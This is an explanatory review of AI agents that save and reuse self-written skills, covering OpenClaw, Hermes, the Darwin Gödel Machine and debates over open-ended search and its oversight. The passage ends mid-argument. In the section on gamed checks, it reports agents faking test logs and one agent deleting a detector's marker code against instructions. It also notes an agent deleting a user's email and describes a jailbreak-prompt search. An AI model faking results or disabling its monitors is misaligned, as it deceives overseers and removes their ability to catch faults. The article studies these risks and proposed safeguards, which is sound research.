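# AI systems that invent and keep new problem-solving methods: risks and oversight

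## What a self-extending system is and how it keeps what it invents

A self-extending system is an AI system that writes new ways of solving problems, saves them, and uses them on later tasks. Unlike most software, which does only what its makers built into it, a self-extending system gains abilities while it works, so it may be able to do more in March than it could in January without an update.

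Here, a method is any reusable procedure for solving a kind of problem. It can be a page of instructions, a short program, or a pattern of behavior that a neural network learned in training. The library is the set of methods a system keeps from one task to the next. Nearly all current self-extending systems are agents, which are language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text) connected to tools that let them read files, run programs or browse the web. Researchers usually call a method saved as a file a "skill". They call an agent "self-evolving" if it changes its own memory, tools, workflow or weights (the numbers that training sets inside the neural network) based on experience. The library can grow even if the agent's underlying language model, called its backbone model, stays the same.

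The idea is older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces one line of it to EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983. EURISKO held its own rules of thumb as editable code, which it could generate, change and test. But its success depended heavily on the user, who read the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. Deciding who removes unproductive methods in current systems, and on what evidence, is still a large part of the difficulty.

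### What counts as keeping a method

An agent that finds a new way to solve a problem may have to find it again the next time, and a notation from Ren and colleagues shows why. They write an agent at time $t$ as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the model's weights and $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold around the model (its prompts, memory, tools and control logic). A separate temporary state, $X_t$, holds the conversation so far, unfinished plans and scratch notes, and the agent typically discards it when the task ends. A one-off solution exists only in $X_t$, so it doesn't carry over to later tasks unless it is saved as a change to $\theta_t$ or $\Sigma_t$. On this account, a skill is a named update to the agent's configuration that the agent retains and reuses, and a skill library is a store of such updates with a rule for retrieving them.

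*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, defines a skill as a tuple $S = (C, \pi, T, R)$: a condition $C$ for when the skill applies, a policy $\pi$ that gives the actions, a condition $T$ for when to stop, and an interface $R$ through which the agent or another skill can call it. The definition excludes a web-search tool, which performs one fixed operation and makes no decisions; a plan, which serves a single session; and a memory of past events, which records what happened rather than how to act. Without the stopping condition, methods could not be built from other methods, because the caller would have no signal to resume.

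*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes self-evolving agents from conventionally retrained models by the "locus of autonomy". Ordinary retraining also makes lasting changes to an AI system, but engineers choose the data and schedule the update. The survey's working definition has three conditions: the update must come from the agent's own experience and address the limits of its own behavior, it must change that behavior persistently, and the system must have some way to explore or to start learning by itself. Training a small model on a fixed set of a larger model's answers fails the first condition, since the data would be the same regardless of what the small model had done.

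The boundary is blurry in practice, and Gao and colleagues treat evolution with no human intervention as an aspiration rather than the norm. *EvoAgent* (2026) describes a system near the boundary, in which the agent devises a skill but a person decides whether to keep it. The agent can propose a skill but cannot save it. The user sees every file the proposal would create and must confirm the proposal, and the server keeps one earlier version in case the user wants to go back. This confirmation is an example of a gate, a test that a proposed change must pass before the system keeps or uses it.

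### One task through the loop

OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two agents that people can install today, write their own skills. OpenClaw had more than 200,000 stars on the software-hosting site GitHub when Jiang and colleagues wrote about it, and Hermes Agent comes from the company Nous Research. Jiang and colleagues divide a skill's life into seven stages, but five steps are enough to follow one task: propose, test, store, retrieve, and revise or delete.

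Suppose a user asks an OpenClaw agent to put a new version of a website on a staging server, a private copy of the site used for testing. The build fails, a password is missing, two services restart in the wrong order, and the site runs only after a dozen corrections. According to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* documentation, the agent then saves the working procedure, either by updating a skill that already covers such tasks or by creating a new one. In case the agent doesn't do this, a separate background process reviews the conversation after the model has completed ten rounds of work and saves any lesson it identifies as useful. Hermes has similar triggers. Nous Research's *Skills System* documentation lists a multi-step workflow worth repeating, a working path found after errors or dead ends, and a correction from the user.

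OpenClaw then tests the skill by checking that its name and description have the right form and that the main file fits a size limit (40,000 bytes by default). It refuses to save the skill if a security scanner reports a critical finding, such as a password written out in the text. None of these checks runs the procedure, so the only evidence that the method works is that it worked once that afternoon. Stricter tests are possible where a program can judge the result. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), skills are also stored as text, but the system uses feedback from program execution to accept or reject each proposed update. A deployment is harder to test that way because every rerun takes time and might break something.

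Each method is stored in an ordinary folder containing a text file called SKILL.md and any scripts and reference documents the method needs. The Hermes template has headings for when to use the skill, the procedure, known pitfalls, and how to confirm that it worked. OpenClaw saves a full copy of the old version before each change and keeps the ten newest copies.

A week later the user wants another deployment. A model can take in only so much text at once, so Nous Research has Hermes load skills from its library in stages. The model first sees a list of names and short descriptions, which takes about 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It opens a skill's full text only when that skill looks relevant, and the reference files only when it needs them. Whether a method gets used therefore depends on a line or so of description. Jiang and colleagues point out that if the description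 is wrong or incomplete, the agent can pick the wrong skill or miss the right one.

This time the restart command has changed and the saved step is misleading. The agent patches the step and carries on. OpenClaw's sample notice for a background change describes a tighter rollback step in a skill called "deploy-staging", and the user can reverse the change by typing "undo". According to Nous Research's *Curator* documentation, Hermes also keeps a ledger of who made each change, what kind of change it was, and which files it changed. Such a record is part of a method's lineage: where the method came from, how it was revised, and what happened when the agent used it.

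OpenClaw moves a learned skill from the active library to an archive after 30 days without activity. By default, Hermes marks a skill as stale after 14 unused days and archives it after 30. Neither agent deletes the file at that point, and the user can restore it. Hermes's automatic cleanup mainly covers skills that its background review created, but according to Nous Research, the same review can rewrite any skill it learns from, including ones the user wrote by hand.

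A person can intervene at several points in this loop. In June 2026, OpenClaw's default was to present a new skill as a pending proposal, which went live only after the user approved it. According to its current documentation, changes now apply immediately by default, and it saves an earlier version so that users can undo them. Users who want to review the background learning first can switch to "propose" mode, and "off" mode stops it altogether. Hermes also makes changes without asking unless the user turns approval on. By default, then, human control in both agents consists of noticing a bad change and reversing it.

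### Text, code and weights

Hermes and OpenClaw keep most of what they learn as text, sometimes with scripts attached. How they store it matters a good deal for oversight.

| | Text | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading it | Open to anyone who knows the language | Open to programmers | Not directly possible |
| Testing it | A model has to follow it, and may interpret it differently each time | Run it on known inputs | Run the whole model on many tasks |
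| Copying it | Copy the file | Copy the file and the software it depends on | Copy the network, or an add-on trained for that network |
| Removing it | Delete the file | Delete the file and repair whatever calls it | Restore an older network or train again |

Each form has advantages and drawbacks. Jiang and colleagues observe that written instructions are easy to author and audit, but that conventional software tests cannot verify them. Code gives the same output for the same input, but it breaks when the interface it was written for changes. Although behavior learned in the weights is opaque, it can capture subtle patterns that nobody has managed to write down as rules. According to Ren and colleagues, changes to the scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights, which are more expensive and more stable and affect everything the model does.

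*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates the risk as medium for an agent that writes new skills to its library, high for one that edits its own standing instructions, and very high for one that updates its weights from experience. These ratings are judgments, not measurements. The guide's example of bounded self-improvement is Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft and stores its skills as small programs without changing the underlying model. The word "bounded" can mislead, though, because an unchanged model can behave very differently when it has a new file to follow, as Ren and colleagues also stress.

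Being able to remove a kept method matters as much for research as for safety, because the obvious way to learn what the method contributes is to remove it and rerun the same tasks. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) calls this straightforward when the knowledge is stored in a memory snapshot, code or prompts, whereas knowledge in the weights needs a specially designed control. Even methods stored in files can be hard to separate. When OpenClaw's agent merges several related skills into one, archiving the originals leaves their steps in the merged version.

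A method can be readable without being effective. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes this point about Agent Workflow Memory, a system that extracts routines from solved tasks and stores them in plain language. A person can audit those routines, but storing them in plain language doesn't test whether they work beyond the tasks that produced them.

### What a library saves and what clutter costs

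A library can greatly shorten the search for a solution. Suppose a problem takes 12 steps to solve and each step is one of 10 basic operations. A blind search has $10^{12}$ (a trillion) possible sequences to try. If the library adds three methods that each do 4 of those steps, the solution is 3 steps long, with 13 options for each step, and the search shrinks to $13^3 = 2{,}197$ sequences.

The system first has to find the methods. If it can tell when a 4-step piece works on its own, it has to search $10^4$ sequences for each piece, or 30,000 for all three, which is still tiny compared with the trillion possible 12-step sequences. If it gets no signal until all 12 steps are right, it has to solve the whole problem once before it has anything to keep, and it saves work only from the next problem onward. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general comparison over a series of future tasks,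 weighing the work that retained products save against what it takes to acquire, maintain and replace them.

If 1,000 useless methods are added to the library, the solution is still 3 steps long, but each step now has 1,013 options, so there are $1{,}013^3$, or about 1.04 billion, possible sequences to search. That is nearly half a million times as many as with the tidy library, though still almost a thousand times fewer than with no library at all. With 9,987 useless methods, each step has 10,000 options, the search is back to a trillion sequences, and the library no longer helps.

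Good retrieval can recover most of the benefit lost to a cluttered store. If the agent sees only the 10 basic operations and the 10 methods that look most relevant, and the three useful methods are among those ten, the search is $20^3 = 8{,}000$ sequences, no matter how many useless methods the store contains. If retrieval misses one of the three, which a single bad description can cause, the agent has to rebuild that method's 4 steps from basic operations. The solution is then 6 steps long, and the search grows to $20^6$, or 64 million sequences.

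A language model can predict well which step is likely to come next, so it doesn't search blindly. These numbers therefore illustrate the problem but don't measure how large it is in a real agent. Developers of such agents do encounter it. Nous Research says it uses automatic cleanup because a neglected library fills with narrow near-duplicates that "pollute the catalog and waste tokens".

### Growth that stays new

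A library can also grow forever without gaining anything new. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a kind of growth that would keep producing something new. A system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3, \ldots$, such as a library's methods in the order the agent saved them. An observer studies the sequence and tries to predict later artifacts. The observer's loss, $\ell(t, T)$, is the size of the error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing only the first $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance.

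The system shows novelty if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at time $t$, pick any later product, and a still later one is harder to predict. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)].$$

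A system is learnable to an observer if seeing more of its history helps the observer predict any given product better. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if it is both novel and learnable.

Random television static is the standard example of why novelty should not be used in its everyday sense. Every frame is different, but once an observer has learned the statistics of static, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the static does not meet the novelty criterion. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the surprises continue, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence does not meet the learnability criterion.

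Whether a system is open-ended also depends on who observes it. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could not learn from the designs, and a sufficiently advanced alien would find nothing new in them. The system is open-ended only for the third observer, a student of aerospace engineering, who would find the designs both new and instructive.

Under this definition, a library of fifty near-copies of a deployment procedure fails on novelty, because another copy would not surprise the observer. Methods written in a notation that people cannot decipher fail on learnability for human readers, even if they improve the agent's performance. The definition covers usefulness and safety only to the extent that the observer builds them into the loss, so a thousand useless methods could meet it if each was surprising in a way that the earlier ones helped to explain.

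Systems can also be open-ended for a while and then stop. AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, kept surprising observers for about a month of training before the novelty leveled off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits in the richness of the tasks and the size of the network. They also count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended, though only within Go, because it kept finding strategies that beat people who had studied its earlier ones. They argue that a language model trained on a fixed body of data is not open-ended, because an observer who has modeled that data has nothing left to learn. But a model also responds to the text it receives, and they allow that changing text could in principle keep it producing new things if something outside the model checks their validity. One source of such text is a library whose contents are fed back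 to the model.

Most current systems fall between static and fully open-ended. The libraries of Hermes and OpenClaw change from week to week, but their developers wrote the rules for when to save a skill, what to scan for and when to archive. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a class of systems whose memory, skills or weights change while the rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating those changes stay largely fixed. A few research systems go further, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code and then uses the edited version to make the next edit. The evidence reviewed in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) indicates that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but it does not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

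A self-extending system can also change some of its rules for improvement. Some of the skills that Ren and colleagues describe act on the agent itself, for instance by writing a new tool or rewriting a prompt. An agent can store such a skill in its library like any other and revise it later, so the library then includes some of the rules for improvement.

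## The case for building open-ended systems

Some researchers want AI systems that go on inventing indefinitely. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a system could outperform people across a wide range of tasks only if it kept producing things that were new to people and that people could learn from. Much of their argument is older than language models. It draws on the work of Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, and of Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who studied artificial evolution, in which a program generates variants of a design and builds on some of them.

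### Why fixed data and fixed goals run out

In 2024, when developers trained language models mainly on internet text, Hughes and colleagues warned that good text might soon run short and doubted that more of it would be enough. They argue that a system learns to invent by doing it, because what counts as new depends on what the system has already produced and what its audience already knows. A dataset could in principle teach this skill, but it would have to show how ideas develop, which people seldom record neatly or completely. Hughes and colleagues would rather have a system work the way science does, making guesses, testing them against evidence and building the next guesses on the results.

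They also expected progress from training on passively collected data to level off soon. That forecast is hard to check now, because developers have moved much of their training to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. This shift fits the argument about experience better than the argument for open-endedness, since people still choose most of the tasks and scoring methods.

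In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman argue against fixed goals because the steps toward an ambitious result rarely resemble the result. They say a search that keeps only what looks closer to the goal throws those steps away. Early electronic computers ran on vacuum tubes, but the engineers who first developed the tubes were working on radio. Anyone judging the inventions of that time by how well they computed would have ignored vacuum tubes.

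In 2008, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley published a small demonstration in which a simulated robot had to get through a maze with dead ends close to the exit. When the search favored controllers that finished nearer the exit, it solved the harder of two mazes in 3 of 40 runs. When it favored controllers that finished somewhere new, regardless of the exit, it solved that maze in 39 of 40.

A maze has a limited number of end points, though, and in a larger space most new things are worthless. Hughes and colleagues describe this as the main historical obstacle to open-ended systems. They think language models remove much of it, because a model trained on human writing has learned much of what people find interesting and can produce sensible variations on a text or program.

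If nobody can tell in advance which steps will matter, a system has to keep many of them. POET, a 2019 system, trained a population of simulated agents on changing obstacle courses and occasionally moved agents from one course to another. Hughes and colleagues report that agents eventually solved courses that direct training could not.

Clune wants to apply this kind of search to AI research itself, so that it invents new learning algorithms and network designs. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) notes that the potential of deep neural networks was unclear to the field for many years, which is a reason to explore many approaches at once. It also cites biological evolution, an open-ended search that produced human intelligence while selecting only for survival and reproduction. This is a single case, and it is unclear how often such a search would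 succeed, since evolution took billions of years and biologists still disagree about whether a rerun would turn out similarly.

### DreamCoder and Voyager

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2020, is an early system that builds its own library. It writes short programs for tasks such as transforming lists or drawing figures, and it repeats a three-part cycle:

1. It searches for programs that solve its tasks, while a neural network suggests which functions to try.
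2. It looks for pieces that its solutions share and turns some of them into new library functions.
3. It trains the network on its solutions and on practice problems, which it makes by running random programs built from the library.

The second part works by compression. Somewhat simplified, DreamCoder looks for the library $L$ that minimizes

$$\text{size}(L) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{size}(p_i \mid L),$$

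where $\text{size}(p_i \mid L)$ is the length of solved program number $i$ once it can call the functions in $L$. Suppose ten solved programs contain the same 12-symbol piece. Written out every time, the piece takes up 120 symbols. As a library function it takes 12 symbols once and one more for each call, or 22 in all, so DreamCoder keeps it. A piece that occurs in only one program would take 13 symbols instead of 12, so it stays out. This is a stricter rule than OpenClaw's, under which an agent can save a procedure that has worked once.

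On list problems, DreamCoder built a function that finds the largest element, used it in a function that finds the n-th largest, and then sorted lists by calling the second function repeatedly. The sorting program would have been too long for the search to find if it had been written with only the starting operations.

*Voyager* (2023) replaced most of this machinery with a language model, GPT-4, playing Minecraft. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's current state and progress. It then writes a program for the task, runs it in the game, and revises it in response to errors until a check shows that the task is done. Voyager stores the verified program in its library. For each new task, a smaller model drafts a general suggestion for solving it, and Voyager uses that suggestion and feedback from the game to look up stored programs that might help.

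Neither system can change how it invents new methods. Voyager's library grows, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that the agent never rewrites the mechanism by which it improves.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had agents rewrite part of that machinery. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving that the change helps. The Darwin version replaces the proof with a test on programming tasks. It starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model's weights never change. Each iteration goes as follows:

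1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from its archive. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have the best chance, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. **Find something to fix.** A second model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. **Edit.** The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
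4. **Test.** The new agent tries 10 programming tasks, and promising agents go on to larger sets.
5. **Keep or discard.** The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. It doesn't have to score higher than its parent.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) describes the second step in more detail. The model that proposes the improvement sees the results of hidden tests and is told to avoid fixes specific to that task. In runs on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, the system sometimes sets a general goal instead, such as preventing empty answers. The paper's probabilities imply that this happens between 25% and 58% of the time, depending on the parent's record.

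Over 80 iterations in about two weeks, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents added ways to view part of a file and replace a single passage, and began making several attempts at a problem and having a model pick the best one.

Zhang and colleagues ran three variants to see which parts of the design mattered. The Polyglot scores below come from a 50-task subset, on which the starting agent scored 14.0%.

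| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference, as Stanley and Lehman would predict. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both. The evidence that agents got better at improving themselves is weaker, because the system still gained 19 of the 30 points when the starting agent wrote every edit. The team repeated runs of the full system only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so it's hard to say how much the SWE-bench gaps would vary from run to run.

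Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, also with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored only slightly higher than the starting agent (36.8% compared with 35.6%). That gain of about one point is weak evidence of general improvement, though Zhang and colleagues interpret both results that way.

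### Agents that gamed their own checks

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which developed the system with Clune's laboratory, reports that some agents faked their test results. An agent would write a fake log of a successful test run without running any tests. The log then became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its change as tested.

The team tried to use the system to stop agents from faking tool calls. The software inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool, so a marker in the model's own text would reveal a faked call. An agent earned up to one point per task for avoiding faked calls and up to a second point for using tools properly throughout. In a run of 150 iterations, agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 with a partial but genuine fix. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that inserted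 the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector could no longer catch faked calls.

The researchers had already hidden the detection code from the agents, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see it. Sakana AI credits the archive with exposing the trick, because it records every change and people could read what agent 114 had done. That worked well for a change of a few dozen lines that produced a suspicious perfect score, but a subtler change that raised the score to 1.7 might have gone unnoticed.

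### Successors in 2026

The 50% figure no longer reflects current performance. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from an agent that used a fairly small open model and already solved 68.3% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. The newer systems' changes to the search are more interesting than their scores.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, changed how the system picks parents. It judges an agent by the combined record of the agent and its descendants. If an agent solved 12 of 30 tasks and its descendants solved 70 of 100, the combined record is 82 of 130, or 63%, compared with 40% for the agent alone. An agent that performs poorly can therefore still rate well as a parent if its descendants succeed. The system outperformed earlier methods while using fewer hours of computing.

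The Mendel system changed the evidence that agents use to choose each edit. An agent can compare its behavior on two tasks, or compare its failure with another lineage's attempt at the same task. With 200 evaluations each, Mendel scored 78.3% on the SWE-bench subset and the Huxley system scored 73.3%, a difference of three tasks. On Polyglot, Mendel scored 93.2% and Huxley 77.9%. The Polyglot agents then tried SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that neither had seen. Mendel's agent scored 26.7% and Huxley's 13.3%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent. Liu and colleagues warn that a mistaken or hostile edit can persist in an agent's descendants.

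*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) went furthest in opening the improvement process to change. The original Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, human-written procedure to propose improvements, but a hyperagent can rewrite that procedure too. This matters most outside programming, where being good at the task doesn't make an agent good at editing code. When hyperagents predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers, their accuracy on test papers rose from 0% to 71%, though the starting agent got 0% partly because it didn't answer in the required format. The hyperagents also wrote tools for tracking scores and a memory for lessons from earlier attempts.

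The team then moved these agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. For this test they held the improvement procedure fixed to measure only its existing quality. In 50 iterations the original procedure typically produced no gain, while the transferred one produced an agent with 63% accuracy. Transferring the procedure alone, without the agent's skills at its earlier tasks, worked about as well (62%). This is fairly direct evidence that a system can learn something general about improving. The advantage faded in longer runs where the procedure could keep changing. After 200 iterations, agents starting from scratch reached 61% and transferred ones 64%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

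Growth in *Hyperagents* also leveled off within a few hundred iterations, possibly because the tasks and tests were fixed. In the main experiments, agents could not change how the system chose parents or scored results. When the team let them rewrite the rule for choosing parents, their versions did no better than the hand-written one.

### How its advocates would keep open-ended search safe

Hughes and colleagues tie safety to their definition of open-endedness. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, they can't oversee it, and the system is no longer open-ended for them. The researchers therefore treat human understanding as part of the minimum specification and suggest favoring designs that explain what they produce or aim to teach people. On this argument, a system that people can no longer understand has failed by its designers' own standard, but it might still work,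 and people might not switch it off.

The second proposal from Hughes and colleagues is that people guide the search with feedback. The system would have to alert them to unexpected and possibly important products. The researchers concede that nobody yet knows how to direct such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended. They also suggest borrowing methods from reinforcement learning that limit exploration or penalize side effects.

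Ecoffet and colleagues explain why open-ended search is difficult to guide. In ordinary training, the designer rewards roughly what they want. In open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions that they hope will lead to it, and the agents that emerge may pursue a different goal. Evolution selected for reproduction, and people ended up with hunger and sexual desire, which no longer track reproduction closely. Breeders have steered evolution successfully, producing tame foxes in about 30 generations. But people also released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, and the toads damaged ecosystems without controlling the pest.

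Because human attention is limited, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of human preferences to help steer the search. They also propose testing whether a search can avoid dangerous regions altogether. In one such test, the search would have to find as many new robot behaviors as possible without ever trying one that drives the robot into a wall. They make few firm recommendations because, they say, the problem had been little studied.

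The main safeguard so far is the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents ran in sandboxes with time limits, and the hyperagents had no general access to the internet. Researchers logged every change in both projects. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do during the search, but it did not stop agent 114 from gaming its score. *Hyperagents* predicts that such safeguards will come under strain as these systems become more capable.

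Open-ended search can also help make other systems safer. For example, *Rainbow Teaming* (Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) searches for prompts that get a language model to produce harmful answers. The system keeps a grid, with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other, and stores the most effective prompt found so far in each cell. One model rewrites a stored prompt to fit another cell, and a second model judges whether the new version works better than the one already there. The prompts succeeded more than 90% of the time against the models tested, and training a model on them made it more resistant. The breadth of the search helps defenders, who want to know about many different weaknesses, but an attacker could run the same search.

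### Who decides what is interesting

Any open-ended search needs something to decide which inventions deserve more work. Hughes and colleagues call it a proxy observer, a component inside the system that stands in for the people outside it. This proxy can be wrong. A language model might select ideas that resemble its training data and reject a strange but important one, which is the same failure that Stanley and Lehman blame on fixed goals. The search might also find products that the proxy rates highly but that aren't actually good.

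Clune, Stanley and Lehman address this problem with OMNI, a 2024 system they developed with Jenny Zhang. They accept that hand-written measures of what is interesting are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They instead ask a language model, which has learned much more from its training about what people find interesting than any formula could capture. Zhang and colleagues cite agent 114, which gamed a simple numerical score, as support for the claim that hand-written measures go wrong in this way.

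The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents by benchmark score, so its results can't show whether a language model's judgment would hold up better under the same selection pressure. Its archive helps only when the score undervalues a good agent, because that agent stays available and may get another chance. When the score overvalues a bad agent, the system builds more agents from it, and somebody has to notice the mistake.

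Ecoffet and colleagues are less worried than most safety researchers about a mismatch between what a search rewards and the goals of the agents it produces. Much of what people value, such as art and justice, came from humans departing from what evolution selected for, so they think it may even be desirable for agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them. They leave open whether those agents would care about people, and suggest studying how human morality evolved and what might make a similar outcome more likely.

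## The case that open-ended growth defeats safety checks made in advance

Developers usually test an AI system before release and take the results as evidence of how it will behave afterward. If the system keeps inventing methods after release, those tests cover only the methods it had when it was tested. Ecoffet and colleagues discussed this problem in 2020 and were, as far as they knew, the first to examine how open-ended search affects AI safety.

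### From the designer's aim to the agent's goals

Their analysis separates the designer's ideal objective, the search's explicit incentives and the agents' own incentives. The ideal objective is everything the designer wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are what the search rewards. The agents' own incentives may match neither, just as human desires can differ from what evolution selected for.

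Suppose a designer wants helpful household robots and runs a simulation in which robots that keep their batteries charged reproduce. The search rewards staying charged, and the designer only hopes that useful skills will follow. A robot from this search might seek out wall sockets, because sockets always led to power in the simulation. In a real kitchen, it could unplug the refrigerator to reach one. Safety researchers call the gap between the designer's aim and the reward a specification problem. When an agent's goals stop making sense in new surroundings, they call it a robustness problem.

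Ecoffet and colleagues compare the tension between creativity and control to a choice between two societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, which might include better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, and the society would probably make little progress. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know what arrangement between these extremes would be best.

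They also doubt that anyone can predict where a search will lead, since a small change to its starting conditions can affect everything that follows. But a search might still have higher-level regularities. To find out, they propose running one for a while, splitting it into copies that make different random choices, and measuring how far the copies drift apart. The three repeated Polyglot runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine offer a little evidence of this kind. Their final scores were close, so the amount of improvement was fairly predictable whatever edits each run made, but the scores measured programming ability, not safety.

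### The risks of deploying first

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that researchers must deal with the risks of open-ended AI before anyone deploys it. They use Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness but apply the term to a wider class of systems that includes language-model agents with persistent memory, because these agents share some of the same mechanisms to a lesser degree.

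The main risk in this argument is unpredictability. A system that has to keep producing new things will produce some that its observers did not foresee, and some could be dangerous, such as a discovery that helps someone make a biological weapon. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people can expect behavior that earns a high reward, but they have no similar basis for predicting what open-ended search will produce. Hughes and colleagues, who want to build these systems, agree that the systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design". Sheth and colleagues cite an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's email after losing an instruction to ask first, but this incident fits the argument less well because it was a failure of memory and had little to do with invention.

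Alignment can also drift. Developers usually judge it by comparing a system's behavior with a stated objective, but an open-ended system has no fixed objective, so its values depend on how the whole process encodes and changes them. An evaluation can become outdated as the system changes, and components that behave well separately can interact badly.

Sheth and colleagues say that open-ended systems are also hard to trace, because small differences early in a run can grow until nobody can reproduce the result or say what caused it. This makes controlled experiments difficult, but reading a record of a run is easier than reproducing it. People used the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive to find out exactly how agent 114 had cheated, without running the search again.

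The paper also lists the risk that long searches will use many resources and may find nothing. One program needed about a million iterations to discover a useful method for packing bins. Another listed risk is that inventions may arrive faster than society can absorb them.

Sheth and colleagues claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse. They do not derive this, and it seems too strong as a general law. A better automatic test, for instance, could make a system safer without slowing it down or narrowing its search.

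The trade-off does hold when safety depends on a fixed amount of human review. Suppose one reviewer works eight hours a day and needs 30 minutes to check a familiar kind of method. The reviewer can check 16 methods a day. If the system produces 160 a day, 90% of them go unchecked. If it produces 16 but they are so unfamiliar that each takes two hours to check, 12 go unchecked.

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes it as an open question whether a self-changing system can preserve a safety property from one cycle to the next without human input. If it can, greater autonomy need not make the system less safe.

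Sheth and colleagues would let developers balance exploration against safety guarantees differently for each use. Art and games can tolerate a lot of exploration with weak guarantees, while drug discovery may call for slower, more cautious search. They mainly want developers to make the choice openly, because a research team that never discusses it may favor speed and novelty by default.

### Proposed remedies

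Sheth and colleagues offer their remedies as directions for research and say that none is a complete solution:

- Cheap monitors could screen every product and pass doubtful ones to a more capable model or a person. People could also decide which products the system may build on.
- A specialized overseer could learn alongside the main system, so that it recognizes kinds of products that did not exist when developers built it. The overseer might itself be open-ended.
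- A complexity budget could limit how much each product differs from the one before, so that people can keep up.
- The search could stay within a set distance of behaviors that people know to be safe, and obey a few rules that never change.
- A separate system could simulate where the search might lead, while a sandbox limits what the main system can do in the meantime.
- Developers could keep updating the alignment training and the safety tests, and try to provoke failures in the whole process as well as in individual models.

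Small steps can add up to large changes even under limits on distance and complexity. If each revision can make a method at most 5% longer, 50 revisions can make it more than 11 times as long. Distance also adds up if the system measures it from its newest product. Measuring from the original safe behaviors prevents this drift but also keeps the search close to them.

An overseer that adapts needs checking too. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers a tower of self-modifying supervisors, each checking the one below. Adding more supervisors can't provide an unconditional guarantee, because nothing checks the one at the top. The tower can still make an undetected failure less likely, which may be all a developer expects of it.

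### The formal argument

Sheth and colleagues also put their case in mathematical terms. Let $h(X_T)$ be the harm from product number $T$, and let $M_t$ be the observer's predictive model after seeing the first $t$ products. The estimated risk is

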